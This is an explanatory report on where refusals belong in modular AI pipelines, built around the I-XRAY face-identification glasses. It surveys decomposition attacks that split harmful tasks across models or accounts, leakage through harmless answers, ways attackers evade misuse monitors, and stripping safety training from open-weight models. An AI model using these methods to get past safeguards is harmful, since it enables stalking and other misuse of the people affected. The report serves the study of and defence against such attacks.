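# Which layer of a modular AI pipeline should carry the refusal

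## What is a modular AI pipeline, and where in it could something say no?

A modular AI pipeline is a chain of separate tools, each taking the previous one's output as its input. Different companies usually make the tools, and each tool also has uses outside the chain. Much software now works this way because connecting existing services is far cheaper than building them. But someone can also assemble a harmful system from parts that are harmless on their own, which makes it hard to tell where in the chain a safeguard, meaning any measure to prevent misuse, could have worked.

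I-XRAY is a small, well-documented example. Two Harvard engineering students, AnhPhu Nguyen and Caine Ardayfio, demonstrated it in autumn 2024. Someone wearing their glasses could look at a stranger and get that person's name, home address and phone number a minute or two later. According to 404 Media's *Someone Put Facial Recognition Tech onto Meta's Smart Glasses*, the first news report on the project, large technology companies had refused to release such glasses because of the dangers. The main parts already existed. "All the tools were there," Nguyen said in The Star's *Two students created face recognition glasses. It wasn't hard* (2024), a republished New York Times report. Writing the code that joined them took four days.

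### One face, five parts

One of the faces belonged to Kashif Hoda, a biotechnology worker who was waiting for a train near Harvard Square when Nguyen asked him for directions. Nguyen was wearing Ray-Ban Meta smart glasses, which people ordinarily buy to take hands-free pictures and video with the camera in the frame. This first part of the pipeline turns the scene in front of the wearer into an Instagram livestream. Context's *Are face-scanning smart glasses a problem or prophecy?* describes how a computer program took screenshots of the stream and face detection software picked out the faces.

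The second part was PimEyes, a subscription face search engine. It takes a picture of a face and returns the addresses of web pages that show the same face. A person might ordinarily use it to find where photographs of themselves have appeared online.

To get from web addresses to a name, the students' software scraped (automatically copied) the pages and passed the text to the third part, a large language model like ChatGPT. The model inferred the person's name, occupation and other details. Extracting facts from messy text is among the most routine tasks for a language model.

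The pipeline then searched for the name on FastPeopleSearch, an online directory compiled from public records and social media profiles, and retrieved home addresses, phone numbers, age and relatives. Someone trying to reach a cousin they have lost touch with could make the same search. Finally, it entered the phone number on Cloaked.com, a website that returns part of a person's social security number, which the tax office and lenders use to identify Americans. Nguyen and Ardayfio wrote in *I-XRAY*, their description of the project, that an accurate phone number got them the first and last digit. Someone could innocently use the same lookup to check whether their own number has leaked. An app on the wearer's phone displayed the results.

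A few minutes after their first conversation, Nguyen walked back to Hoda and asked whether he was the person who worked on minority issues for Muslims in India. Hoda, a former journalist, had written about marginalised communities there. The captions on the students' video got his name wrong, and the video makes the system look faster and more reliable than it was. The students said a search took a minute and a half and worked on about a third of the people they tried. A pipeline that fails two times in three without any interference can make a weak safeguard look strong.

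Nguyen and Ardayfio wrote that any hidden camera or discreet phone picture could replace the glasses, and that I-XRAY would be just as dangerous if smart glasses did not exist. The camera therefore has many substitutes, meaning other tools that can do the same job when one layer refuses. They are right about the flow of information, but perhaps understate the role of the glasses. A phone pointed at a stranger's face is easier to notice than the glasses, which the students chose because they look almost exactly like ordinary ones.

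The students also said that the language model made the chain automatic. Before such models, a patient person could have opened the pages that a face search returned, worked out the name and typed it into a directory. The model did the reading and guesswork, so nobody had to do these steps by hand. They told Context that ChatGPT was inefficient for this purpose and that a specialised tool would be faster. They thought recognition would take ten seconds if they controlled the whole system, including the camera feed and a database.

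### The five layers, and what a refusal looks like in each

A layer is one of five places in a pipeline where a safeguard can sit. The device is the hardware that captures the input. The foundation model is a large general-purpose AI model that many products are built on. The API (application programming interface) lets other people's software use a model or service running on its owner's computers. The application is the product people use, such as a website or phone app. The data source is any website, directory or database from which the pipeline draws information.

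These layers do not match the five parts of I-XRAY one for one. The people directory, the social security lookup and the web pages behind the PimEyes results are all data sources. The API is easy to overlook because it is a connection between parts. Software usually uses an API to send text to a language model on a company's computers. Someone who runs an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download, does not need that connection and so bypasses the API layer.

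One party's application can also be another party's component, as Neumann and Singh (2026) point out in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*. For example, PimEyes is an application to subscribers who use its website, but it was a component to the builder of I-XRAY. For consistency, PimEyes counts as an application throughout this report.

A refusal occurs whenever a layer does not do what someone asks of it. Examples include a chatbot turning down a question, a blocked account, and a camera that locks.

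| Layer | Where it appears in I-XRAY | Who controls it | What a refusal there would look like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device | The smart glasses | Meta | The camera locks and no livestream starts |
| Foundation model | The language model that reads the web pages | The model's developer | The model answers that it will not work out who a stranger is |
| API | The connection from the students' software to the model | The company that hosts the model | The company suspends an account that keeps sending requests about strangers |
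| Application | The face search website | PimEyes | The site blocks the user, or returns no results for a certain face |
| Data source | The people directory, the number lookup and the scraped pages | The operator of each site | The directory shows no entry for a name, or a page blocks automatic copying |

Many safeguards do not refuse anything. The glasses have a small light that shows bystanders when the camera is recording. Hoda did not notice it, but the light would not have stopped anything by itself even if he had. An audit log is also a safeguard that cannot refuse, but it lets somebody reconstruct a misuse afterwards.

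The remaining term, benign component, means a part whose ordinary use is lawful and harmless and which would pass a safety test on its own. The glasses and the language model clearly fit this definition, but PimEyes is a harder case. The British privacy group Big Brother Watch has described it as stalkerware, a description that the head of PimEyes, Giorgi Gobronidze, calls baseless. In *Could Strangers Become a Thing of the Past?*, a Harvard Crimson interview with the students, Henkel and Kremer mention reports that people have used PimEyes to stalk women and young girls. So a component can be more or less benign, and a chain can raise the problem even if some of its parts are not blameless, as long as no single part does the whole harm.

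### Why none of the owners sees the whole chain

While I-XRAY ran, each company handled one part of the process. Meta received a livestream, on a platform meant partly for livestreams. PimEyes received a picture of a face. Whoever hosted the language model received some web pages and a question about who they described, and FastPeopleSearch received a name to search for. The students' own software connected these steps, and none of the companies ran it.

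Academic work on AI supply chains had described this situation before I-XRAY existed. In *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023) gave an example close to the students' design, in which one service detects a face in a video stream, another identifies the person, and a third system records the sighting and raises an alert. They argued that typically no single actor has overall control of such a chain. They called the limit of what each actor can see the "accountability horizon", and noted that a company may have little understanding of others even one or two steps away. AI services also sell access on standard contracts, bill by the request, and typically make few checks, if any, on who their customers are or what they intend.

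An outsider could try to draw the map instead, using public documents. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) tried something like this for the AI industry. Their software searched public documents month by month from November 2022 and extracted every relationship between organisations that it could find. From more than 13,000 documents, they assembled a network of about 9,700 actors. They describe the layers of AI development as fairly well understood but the links between actors as sparsely documented, and they acknowledge that public documents leave out private deals. A two-person project with no contract or press release would be even harder to find this way, at least until its builders published something about it, such as a video.

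Limited sight is part of the explanation, but engineers also learn to treat the rest of the chain as somebody else's business. For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 AI engineers in companies, universities and open source projects. The engineers readily acknowledged that AI could do harm, but almost always saw dealing with it as a job for others in the chain. One compared himself to a maker of pipe-making equipment whose customer goes on to make gun barrels: "I don't know how I stop [harm], because I didn't make the gun."

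The companies in the I-XRAY case answered in much the same way. Meta's spokesperson Andy Stone wrote that what the students had done would work with any camera, phone or recording device. Gobronidze told Context that responsibility for the content lay with its publishers, not with the search engines that index it. Each statement is defensible on its own, and Stone's agrees with what the builders wrote about hidden cameras. But together, such statements leave nobody responsible for the combined result, which is where the danger lay. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) observes that a risk may arise from the interaction of several suppliers' technologies and stay hidden until someone uses the system.

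A company that owns most of the chain is an important exception. In June 2026 WIRED reported that Meta had placed a dormant face recognition system, NameTag, in the phone app for its smart glasses, an app with more than fifty million installations. SmarterArticles' *Meta Built Face Recognition for Smart Glasses* (2026) explains that the glasses would capture a face, software on the wearer's phone would turn it into a faceprint (a string of numbers computed from the face), and the phone would compare that with stored faceprints. A company in that position can see the whole chain and could refuse at almost any point in it. It also has no outside supplier who might refuse in its place.

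### What counts as holding up

A safeguard has held up if it still stopped most of the misuse it was meant to stop after people tried to get around it, and if the evidence comes from someone other than its maker. The standard is "most" because hardly any safeguard stops everything. Attempts to get around it matter because we learn little from a safeguard that nobody has challenged. The outside evidence can come from a reporter's own trial or a court's findings.

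PimEyes shows how a refusal can fall short. After the video spread, the company blocked the students' accounts for breaking its terms of service, and Gobronidze said that its developers had added safeguards to "prevent future abuse". The block was a real refusal, but it came after the demonstration, and it is unclear whether the students could have signed up again under other names. Gobronidze's statement is the only evidence for the new safeguards.

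Makers have an interest in sounding reassuring, and NameTag shows that their reassurances can be far from the facts. Constantin (2026), in *Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app*, reported that Meta had said the software "does not exist". WIRED had found it on people's phones, and Meta removed it a day after the story appeared. Stone described it as "purely exploratory".

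The accountability horizon also means that even an honest maker can't tell whether a user who leaves has stopped searching or moved to a substitute. PimEyes can count the accounts it blocks, but not the people who give up on it and take the same photograph to FaceCheck.id, a rival the students also name.

One piece of evidence from the I-XRAY case looks more promising, and it comes from a source other than PimEyes. LISNews' *Meta smart glasses can be used to dox anyone in seconds* recounts an attempt to identify Joseph Cox, a reporter at 404 Media, which failed because Cox had opted out of PimEyes. Here the application refused on behalf of the person in the picture. This suggests that an opt-out can work, but it doesn't show that this one worked reliably, because it was a single trial of a system that failed on most people anyway, and there is no sign that anyone then tried another search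 engine.

### What the builders did next

The students spent a month deciding whether to publish the video. According to Henkel and Kremer, Ardayfio reasoned that the people who would learn that such tools exist outnumbered possible abusers by several orders of magnitude. The students kept the code private and published a guide to removing personal details from face search engines and people directories. Investors wrote to offer them money to develop the glasses, but Ardayfio said they did not want to commercialise the project. They later presented it in several Harvard courses and, according to the Harvard Library Innovation Lab, discussed it with the internet law professor Jonathan Zittrain.

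Keeping the code private was a form of restraint, but no layer of the pipeline imposed it. It probably did not delay imitators much, because the original took four days to write and Ardayfio himself expected others to recreate it. The two later left Harvard, and in August 2025 they announced Halo X, a $249 pair of smart glasses. The glasses continuously listen to, record and transcribe the wearer's conversations, according to Slashdot's *Harvard Dropouts To Launch 'Always On' AI Smart Glasses*.

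## Why can parts that are each harmless add up to a harmful whole?

The language model in I-XRAY received the text of some web pages and a request to identify the person they described. A recruiter checking a candidate's background or someone researching a family tree might ask the same thing. Nothing in the text showed that the pages came from a search for a stranger's face, or that the answer would immediately be looked up in a people directory, so the model could not have refused the students without also refusing the family historian.

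### Why the model can't see the harm

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor built a general argument on this difficulty in *AI safety is not a model property*, a 2024 essay in their newsletter, AI Snake Oil. The first premise is that harm usually depends on context, meaning what someone does with an output and to whom. Their main example is phishing, in which a fraudster's email tricks people into clicking a link or opening an attachment. The email may only mention an urgent project deadline. It is malicious because of the web page behind the link or the contents of the attachment.

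The second premise is that the person misusing the model controls how much of this context it receives. A fraudster can ask for an email about a deadline and never mention the fake web page. A more capable model would not solve the problem, because the request lacks the information that matters.

A fraudster and an honest office worker can therefore send a model the same words. The model then has to help both or refuse both, and refusing the office worker is a false refusal. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the only way to make a model refuse to write phishing emails is to make it refuse to write emails. They find the same pattern in biology, where most of what a would-be bioterrorist needs to ask is about synthetic biology in general. The pattern also appears in disinformation, because someone can ask for an accurate summary of a news story and add the misleading context afterwards.

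The essay allows some exceptions to its rule. Sexual images of children are wrong however they are used, so a model needs no context to refuse. Reproducing copyrighted text that the model has memorised is another exception. Narayanan and Kapoor originally included intimate images made without the subject's consent, but a reader pointed out that a model cannot tell whether the subject consented. They corrected the footnote and now treat such images as an excellent example of their rule. They added that many developers refuse to generate any nudes, and that this is a worthwhile tradeoff, whereas refusing to write any emails would be hard to justify.

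Although it appears in a footnote, that correction changes the argument. A model that cannot tell a misuse from a legitimate request can still refuse both, provided that people can do without the legitimate use. Whether it should refuse therefore depends on how much that use is worth, which varies by task. Reading web pages about a person is valuable to many people, so I-XRAY's use of the language model is one of the cases where refusing would deprive legitimate users of a lot.

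*AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepts a number of the essay's points but objects to blanket statements. It argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the surrounding system. The two sides are closer than their titles suggest, since Narayanan and Kapoor also say that training models to refuse is not useless. They would put the main defences against misuse elsewhere, such as in scanners for incoming email.

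### Two models that are safe alone

The essay argues from examples. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024), published in 2025 by the machine learning conference ICML, provides a measurement. It considers an adversary with access to several models. At each turn, the adversary picks a model, sends it a prompt and reads the reply, with all the earlier replies available. The adversary wins if any output passes a fixed test for the malicious goal within a set number of turns, and otherwise loses.

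A model is "safe" here if an adversary can't misuse it without the help of another model. A strong model can be safe because it refuses harmful requests, and a weak one because it isn't capable enough to carry them out. But many malicious tasks consist of a hard part that is harmless and an easy part that is harmful. The adversary can give the hard part to the strong model and the easy part to the weak one, without having to trick the strong model into breaking its rules. This is a form of decomposition, which means splitting a task into smaller tasks that each look harmless, although here only the strong model's part has to look harmless.

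In the main experiment, the goal was to produce a useful program with a deliberate security hole. The researchers used 100 programming problems with three possible holes each, for a total of 300 cases. They combined three versions of Anthropic's Claude 3 with five weaker open-weight models. They also tested each model alone, first on the whole task in a single prompt and then on both halves in turn. The second test was needed to tell whether any gain came from combining models or just from splitting the task. Claude 3 Opus, the strongest model, scored 0% on both tests.

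| Weaker model | Alone, in one prompt | Alone, in two steps | Combined with Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 10.0% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 4.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 2.0% | 3.3% | 42.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 24.3% | 17.0% | 49.7% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 25.3% | 16.3% | 31.3% |

In the paper's best-known result, shown in the third row, two models that almost never succeeded alone succeeded 43% of the time together, the largest gain among the fifteen combinations. Mistral and Mixtral succeeded about a quarter of the time without help, so they were hardly safe to begin with, and Llama 2 13B did poorly even with help. Still, combining models beat using either one alone in nearly every case.

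Jones and colleagues acknowledge that their test relied on language models. Claude 3 Opus wrote the programming problems, and GPT-4 judged whether each program worked and contained the security hole. Hiring experts to judge 12,000 outputs would have cost too much, and even some of the researchers struggled to judge the code without a model's help. Jones and colleagues argue that a jump from 3% to 43% is too large for grading errors to explain. That is probably right, although if GPT-4 overrates polished code, its grading would favour the combination.

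A second experiment avoids this problem because the researchers graded the results themselves without knowing which method had produced them. They combined an image generator that refuses to make explicit pictures with an older open-weight one that makes poor pictures. When the task was to make explicit pictures of people in unrealistic settings, such as eating lunch in space, the pair succeeded 30% of the time, while neither model alone exceeded 2%. The researchers did not try very hard to break the strong models' refusals directly, and note that a determined attempt might have worked better on some tasks. All the models date from 2024 or earlier.

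### How harmless answers leak a harmful total

In those experiments the weak model still did something openly harmful. I-XRAY had no such step, and neither do the attacks studied in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2024). The paper argues that a model can give away forbidden knowledge through answers that are each acceptable, because the facts in them can be combined. Privacy researchers had found the same problem years earlier. Removing names from a dataset did not make the people in it anonymous, since a few ordinary details together could fit only one person. I-XRAY likewise got a name by combining details from several unremarkable web pages.

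To measure the leak, Glukhov and colleagues used multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology and chemistry, and treated the correct option as the forbidden knowledge. A small model acted as the adversary. It asked a larger model a series of related, innocent-looking questions and then used the replies to answer the original one. If *p* is the small model's confidence in the correct option beforehand and *q* its confidence afterwards, then

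leak = *q* × log(*q* / *p*).

The logarithm reflects how many times more confident the adversary has become. Multiplying by *q* makes the measure also depend on how confident the adversary ends up. Going from 10% to 90% confidence and going from 0.1% to 0.9% are both ninefold increases, but only the first leaves the adversary almost sure. With natural logarithms, the formula gives about 2 for the first and 0.02 for the second.

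The researchers chose questions that the larger model's input and output filter flagged when asked directly. With Mistral 7B as the adversary, decomposition leaked an average of 0.95 in biology, against 0.43 for a standard method of talking a model out of its refusals. For comparison, someone who starts with a blind guess among four options and becomes 80% sure has gained 0.93. Decomposition also set off the filter less often, about once in every three attacks, while the standard method set it off slightly more than once per attack. In chemistry the gap in leakage was smaller, and for Mistral it could have been chance.

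Glukhov and colleagues then asked how much value honest users would lose under a guaranteed defence. Suppose the developer allows each answer to leak at most ε on average, and the answer to the worst possible question would leak *L*. A simple defence is to give the real answer with probability ε/*L* and otherwise return nothing. Honest users then get ε/*L* of the value they had before. If *L* is 1 and ε is 0.1, the model answers one time in ten.

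Leaks also add up over a series of questions. Under favourable assumptions, *k* answers can leak up to *k* × ε in total, so keeping the total at 0.1 over twenty questions means allowing only 0.005 for each. The model would then answer one question in 200. The developer could restrict this treatment to sensitive subjects, but it would still apply in full to honest students of those subjects. Glukhov and colleagues also prove, more generally, that any defence that keeps to the limit can remain very useful to someone trying to learn only if what they want to know is sufficiently different from the forbidden knowledge.

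These are worst-case results, and a developer might accept less than a guarantee. But the same basic effect also appears in newer systems. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) reports that when a model holds a secret and correctly refuses to reveal it, its harmless replies still carry information about it. An adversary trained to exploit this recovered full social security numbers from test agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

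### Splitting tasks on newer models

Two later projects extended the tests to newer models. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) assembled fifty biology questions that strong models refused and weak models got wrong. GPT-5 answered 1.3% of them correctly when asked directly. When a weak model split the questions and combined the answers, the rate was 45% to 51%, depending on the method.

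The real advantage to an attacker is smaller than these figures suggest, because the questions were multiple choice and blind guessing would score much better than 1.3%. The question selection also favoured decomposition, since it kept only about one in a hundred candidates. But when the researchers tested harmless questions that the strong model would answer directly, splitting them made the results worse. So the gain on the refused questions came from getting around the refusal, not from a general benefit of working in small steps.

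In *Magnet*, Isak and Dressman (2026) gave nine recent models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google two harmful tasks, one of them a phishing kit, already split into steps. They varied how the steps were delivered. The attack succeeded 18.7% of the time when all the steps were in one prompt, 26% when they came one by one in a single conversation, and 37.4% when each step had its own conversation. Outright refusals became rarer across the same three conditions. An attack counted as a success if a language model judged that it met at least half the points on a checklist. For some of the nine models, spreading the steps out made little difference.

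The steps had the same content in all three versions, which differed in how much of the series the model could see at once. This suggests that a safeguard that sees more of the series could do better.

### What a view of the whole series adds

Narayanan and Kapoor concede this in another footnote. A company that runs a model on its own computers can review an account's hundreds of queries, which they consider much easier than judging each query as it arrives. A fraudster who sends one innocent request still looks like the office worker, but not after also asking for a copy of a bank's login page and for help hiding where a link leads. This weakens the second premise of their argument, because the user no longer fully controls the context.

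Experiments partly support this. Brown and colleagues kept the thirty most suspicious prompts from each user and had a language model judge them together. Judging whole users instead of single prompts raised the score of the better of their two detectors from 0.71 to 0.86, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect separation of harmful from harmless. Attackers could still weaken the detector by mixing the harmful questions with many innocent ones.

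Isak and Dressman designed their detector, also called Magnet, to counter that trick. Experts first list the components that each kind of attack requires. After every conversation, a language model identifies which of these components the replies supplied, and Magnet adds them to a permanent inventory for that user. It raises an alarm when the inventory contains enough of the components for any attack on the list. Innocent conversations add nothing to the inventory, so padding doesn't dilute it. Magnet caught 75.0% of attacks, while a detector that evaluated each conversation separately caught 44.6%. But Magnet can only find attacks that an expert has already broken down into components, and the test assumed that attackers stay on one account and don't adapt.

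Timing is a further problem. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) tested seventeen monitor set-ups on transcripts of AI agents, which carry out tasks using tools such as email. The monitors they recommend scored 0.95 on the same scale at telling whether a split-up task was harmful, but none of the seventeen was good at raising its first alarm between the agent's first harmful step and the completion of the task. A later alarm may help to catch the culprit, but it can't bring back stolen data.

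Detectors can also do much worse in independent tests. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) audited a monitor that rereads the whole conversation after each turn and stops it once enough suspicion has built up. The monitor caught 306 of 2,526 successful attacks (12.1%) and wrongly flagged 15.1% of harmless conversations, so flagging conversations at random would have done slightly better. The attackers' requests stayed polite, so suspicion never built up. Magnet has not yet been tested independently.

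### Many accounts, and many companies

An attacker who knows that a company watches accounts can open more of them. *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction* (2026) cites one provider's report of about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and of a single network that ran more than 20,000 at once. The account owners wanted to copy a model by collecting its answers, but someone could also split a harmful task across many accounts.

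To find such attacks, a monitor has to compare accounts. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, built one that groups similar requests from different users and sends suspicious groups to a language model for closer review. They tested it on split-up hacking tasks hidden in simulated traffic, with a hundred harmless conversations for every harmful one. Their monitor caught 65.8% of the attacks, while the best version of an ordinary monitor caught 55%. Both falsely flagged 1.47% of harmless conversations, which would mean 14,700 false refusals per million.

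The result improved to 81–87% when there was a tenth as much harmless traffic to search through. Real services have far more harmless traffic than either test. Six people who fully understood how the monitor worked then spent two months attacking successive versions of it. Some found they could scatter an attack across groups by renaming files or changing vocabulary, and the team revised the design in response. Brown and colleagues say the monitor helps but does not solve the problem.

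*TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) learns to recognise pieces of the same harmful plan from their content alone, without any account information. It caught more than 76% of previously unseen harmful plans, with false alarms on fewer than 0.2% of harmless requests. A few months later, the same lead author published a much bleaker analysis, *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026).

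Three accounts might each ask a service for one component of a harmful program. The accounts could belong to three strangers with ordinary projects, or to one person who combines the answers outside the service. The service receives identical requests in both cases, so it must treat them identically. This is Narayanan and Kapoor's argument applied to a whole service instead of a model. The attacker again controls the missing context, which here is that one person receives all the answers.

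Sun and colleagues worked out how well an ideal defender could do in this position, one that remembers every request and knows exactly what each answer is good for. If the attacker gets only one try at each piece, the best achievable result is

attack success = 1 − *B*/*D*,

where *B* is the number of innocent look-alike requests that the defender refuses, and *D* is the number it would have to refuse to stop every attack. (Success cannot fall below zero.) Safety therefore has a fixed price in false refusals. With 91 test tasks and 11,393 innocent requests for the same components, stopping every task meant refusing 17.5% of the innocent requests. Stopping a quarter of the tasks cost 2.2%.

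Even this trade-off fails if attackers can retry, because they learn something from each refusal about what gets through. The researchers tested ten policies, including TwinGate, and allowed each to refuse no more than 1% of the look-alikes and 0.5% of unrelated traffic. All ten either exceeded those limits or failed to stop the attacks. On kinds of task that were new to the defences, attackers succeeded at least 99% of the time on the first attempt and always by the second.

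These results depend on the accounts being impossible to link, and real attackers are often less careful. In the two-month trial, Brown and colleagues found that people reused variants of the same attack after switching accounts. The provider with 24,000 fraudulent accounts noticed shared payment methods and coordinated timing. The analysis by Sun and colleagues also allows a defence when ordinary users keep recognisable accounts over time, since a service can then be warier of newcomers. Because analysing the requests more cleverly would not be enough, they suggest making identities more reliable, making new accounts costly, or controlling what people can do with the answers.

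I-XRAY is harder still, because the students divided the work among companies instead of accounts. The language model's host could have noticed one account repeatedly asking whom a set of web pages described. That would probably have separated a heavy user from a family historian, though not from a recruiter, and it would have missed someone who looked up a single stranger. No single company's records would have contained the face, the name and the home address together. Magnet's inventory works only if all the components pass through the same service. PimEyes, the language model's host and FastPeopleSearch would have had to share records of their users' searches to build one for I-XRAY, which would itself create a sensitive database of who had been searching for whom.

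## What does a layer need in order to refuse well?

Each company in the I-XRAY chain could have refused to do its part, even though none saw the whole chain. Whether a refusal would have done any good depends on four questions, which the next five sections cover for each layer.

- Does the layer know the purpose of the request? In other words, does it receive any information that differs between a harmful use and an innocent one?
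- Can the person it refuses remove the refusal?
- Is there a substitute?
- How much legitimate use does the refusal cost?

A layer has to do well on more than one question to refuse well. A chatbot that recognised every stalker would still prevent little stalking if they could all switch to another chatbot. A people directory could keep stalkers from using it by closing down, without knowing anyone's purpose, but people looking for a lost cousin would lose it too.

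### Where the knowledge is

The question about purpose has a precedent in computer networking. In *End-to-End Arguments in System Design*, Saltzer, Reed and Clark (1984) asked which part of a system should perform a given function. Their answer, the end-to-end argument, became a core design principle of the internet. According to this argument, if a function can be implemented "completely and correctly" only with the knowledge and help of the application at the ends of the network, the network cannot provide it as a feature of its own. The network can sometimes provide an incomplete version, which may be useful "as a performance enhancement".

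"End-to-End Arguments in System Design" uses copying a file from one computer to another as its main example. The disk may misread the file, a program may garble it, the network may lose part of it, or either computer may crash. A perfect network would remove only one of these dangers. The receiving program therefore has to read back its stored copy and compute a checksum (a short number that almost certainly changes if the file does) so that it can be compared with the original's. Once that check exists, a more reliable network only reduces how often the file has to be sent again.

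Programmers at MIT used a network that checked data each time it travelled from one gateway computer to the next, and they assumed that this was enough protection. But one faulty gateway occasionally swapped two bytes while copying data within its own memory, where the network's check did not apply. The errors gradually corrupted the source files of an operating system, and the owners had to correct them by hand from old listings. The check was useful for what it covered, but the programmers had treated it as complete. An application builder who assumes that the language model will refuse anything harmful makes the same mistake.

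Preventing misuse is often a function of this kind, because a model usually lacks the context that makes a request harmful. Saltzer and colleagues also describe two possible drawbacks of performing a function at a low level. Many applications share that level, so those that don't need the function still bear its overhead, and the lower level may have less information to work with. In an AI pipeline, the first drawback leads to false refusals, and the second leads to both false refusals and missed misuse.

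"End-to-End Arguments in System Design" calls its argument a guideline, not an absolute rule, and warns that identifying the ends takes care. In a live phone call, for example, a short gap does little damage because the listener can ask the speaker to repeat something. Someone playing back a recorded message can't ask, so accuracy in the lower layers matters more. The right place for a function can therefore depend on what people use the system for, even when the data is the same.

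### When the person at the end is the problem

In the file example, both ends want the file to arrive. Clark and Marjory Blumenthal later revisited this assumption in *The end-to-end argument and application design*, observing that people now often communicate with others they don't trust, such as the senders of spam. They propose a "trust-to-trust" version of the argument, in which a function belongs "at a point where it can be trusted to do its job". For spam, that point is often a mail server in the middle. A filter there can compare messages going to many recipients, so it may have more information than the recipient's own computer.

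In I-XRAY, the students' own software had the most information about the purpose. A stalker who wrote such software would have no reason to make it refuse. Clark and Blumenthal leave the choice of whom to trust to the people who use the application, but Kashif Hoda, whom the students identified, was not using any part of I-XRAY. Protecting him requires an operator who knows enough about the purpose and is also willing to turn the user down. Those two requirements conflict, since knowledge of the purpose tends to be greatest close to the user.

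The same problem raises the question of whether someone can remove a refusal. The clearest case is an open-weight model, which runs on the user's own computer. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research review written with guidance from over 100 experts, explains that users can retrain such a model to undo its safety training, or delete the code meant to prevent harmful use. The developer can't recall the copies or make anyone install a fix. Some developers try to suppress the dangerous knowledge itself, but the *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which retraining on fewer than 100 examples reversed this.

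Someone who strips the refusals from a downloaded model has to do it only once, and can then give the altered copy to others. PimEyes has more control over the people it blocks, because the block is on the company's own computers. A blocked person may manage to open another account, but the company can block that one too.

### How many flags are right?

The burden on legitimate users depends heavily on how common misuse is. In an example with invented numbers, a filter catches 95% of bad requests and wrongly flags 1% of good ones. It receives a million requests at each of two services, one where misuse is rare and one where it is common.

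| | 1 request in 10,000 is bad | 1 request in 5 is bad |
|---|---|---|
| Bad requests | 100 | 200,000 |
| Bad requests flagged | 95 | 190,000 |
| Good requests flagged | 9,999 | 8,000 |
| Share of flags that are right | 0.9% | 96% |

The filter is equally accurate at both services and wrongly refuses 1% of good requests at each, but each false refusal prevents far less misuse at the first. The first service turns away about 105 good requests for every bad one it stops, while the second turns away about one good request for every 24 bad ones it stops. For half its flags to be right, the first service would need a filter that wrongly flagged only about one good request in 10,500.

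A general-purpose language model probably resembles the first service more than the second, since people use it for everything from recipes to homework. A website that does only one sensitive thing may be closer to the second, although that is a guess about its users. The calculation depends on the prevalence of emerging AI risks, which Bengio and colleagues list among the things that lack good measurements.

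A service with little misuse can reduce wrong flags by applying the filter to fewer requests. Suppose that all 100 bad requests are among 10,000 that ask the model to identify a person. If the service filters only those 10,000, it still catches 95 bad requests but wrongly flags just 99 good ones, so about half its flags are right. The service can also respond to a flag with something milder than a refusal, such as asking the user's purpose or having an employee review the request. A wrong flag then does less harm to the user, though reviewing 10,000 flags to find 95 bad requests would be expensive.

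### How much harm does a refusal prevent?

A filter can be accurate and still prevent very little. A rough estimate of its effect is

share of harm prevented = share of harmful use that passes through the layer × share of that use caught × share of those refused who find no substitute.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a language model handles 60% of the harmful use and catches 90% of it, but only 10% of the people it refuses can't find another model. It prevents 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 5.4% of the harm. A rare face index (a searchable collection of faceprints that few others could build) handles 80% of the harmful use and catches only half of it. But 60% of the people it refuses can't find another index, so it prevents 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 24% of the harm.

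The model has a much better filter, but its refusals prevent less than a quarter as much harm. A perfect filter would raise the model's figure only from 5.4% to 6%. So a company that reports a 90% success rate at refusing harmful requests has given only one of the three numbers that matter.

Counting substitutes also gives companies an excuse not to refuse. Each may be right that refusing alone would achieve little, even though refusing together would achieve a lot. If the other models in the example also began to refuse, so that 60% of those turned away found no substitute instead of 10%, the first model's refusals would prevent 32.4% of the harm, with no improvement to its own filter. Bengio and colleagues describe a similar problem with marginal risk, which is the extent to which releasing a model increases risk beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. They warn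 that small increases from successive releases can add up even if each looks acceptable on its own.

The formula weights every harmful use equally, which probably overstates the safeguard's benefit, since the most dangerous users may also be the most determined to find a substitute. But it understates the benefit when it assigns no value to a refusal because the person eventually finds another tool. The search may take weeks, or the other tool may work badly, and either could spare some victims.

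### From safeguard tests to a risk estimate

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) gives a more careful version of this estimate for a hypothetical developer. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. This one concerns beginners who want an AI assistant's help to cause large-scale harm.

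Experts first write a representative set of harmful requests. A red team, whose members are paid to get past the safeguards, then tries to get answers to them. The developer records how long each member spends on this and how many requests succeed. If a member does something that would have led to a ban, the developer adds the time it would take to get a new account. The developer then plots a curve of how much time the safeguards add for an attacker.

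The next step turns time into risk. The developer estimates

risk = *a* × *D* × average chance that an attempt succeeds,

where *a* is the expected number of attempts and *D* is the expected damage from a successful one. The average takes account of how long different people are willing to keep trying. Without safeguards, someone who makes *Q* requests a day needs *r*/*Q* days for *r* requests. With safeguards they need *r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*) days, where *E*(*r*) is the extra time that the red team's results imply. If the answers would take 20 days to collect and getting past the refusals takes another 30 (these numbers are also invented), anyone who gives up before day 50 never gets them all.

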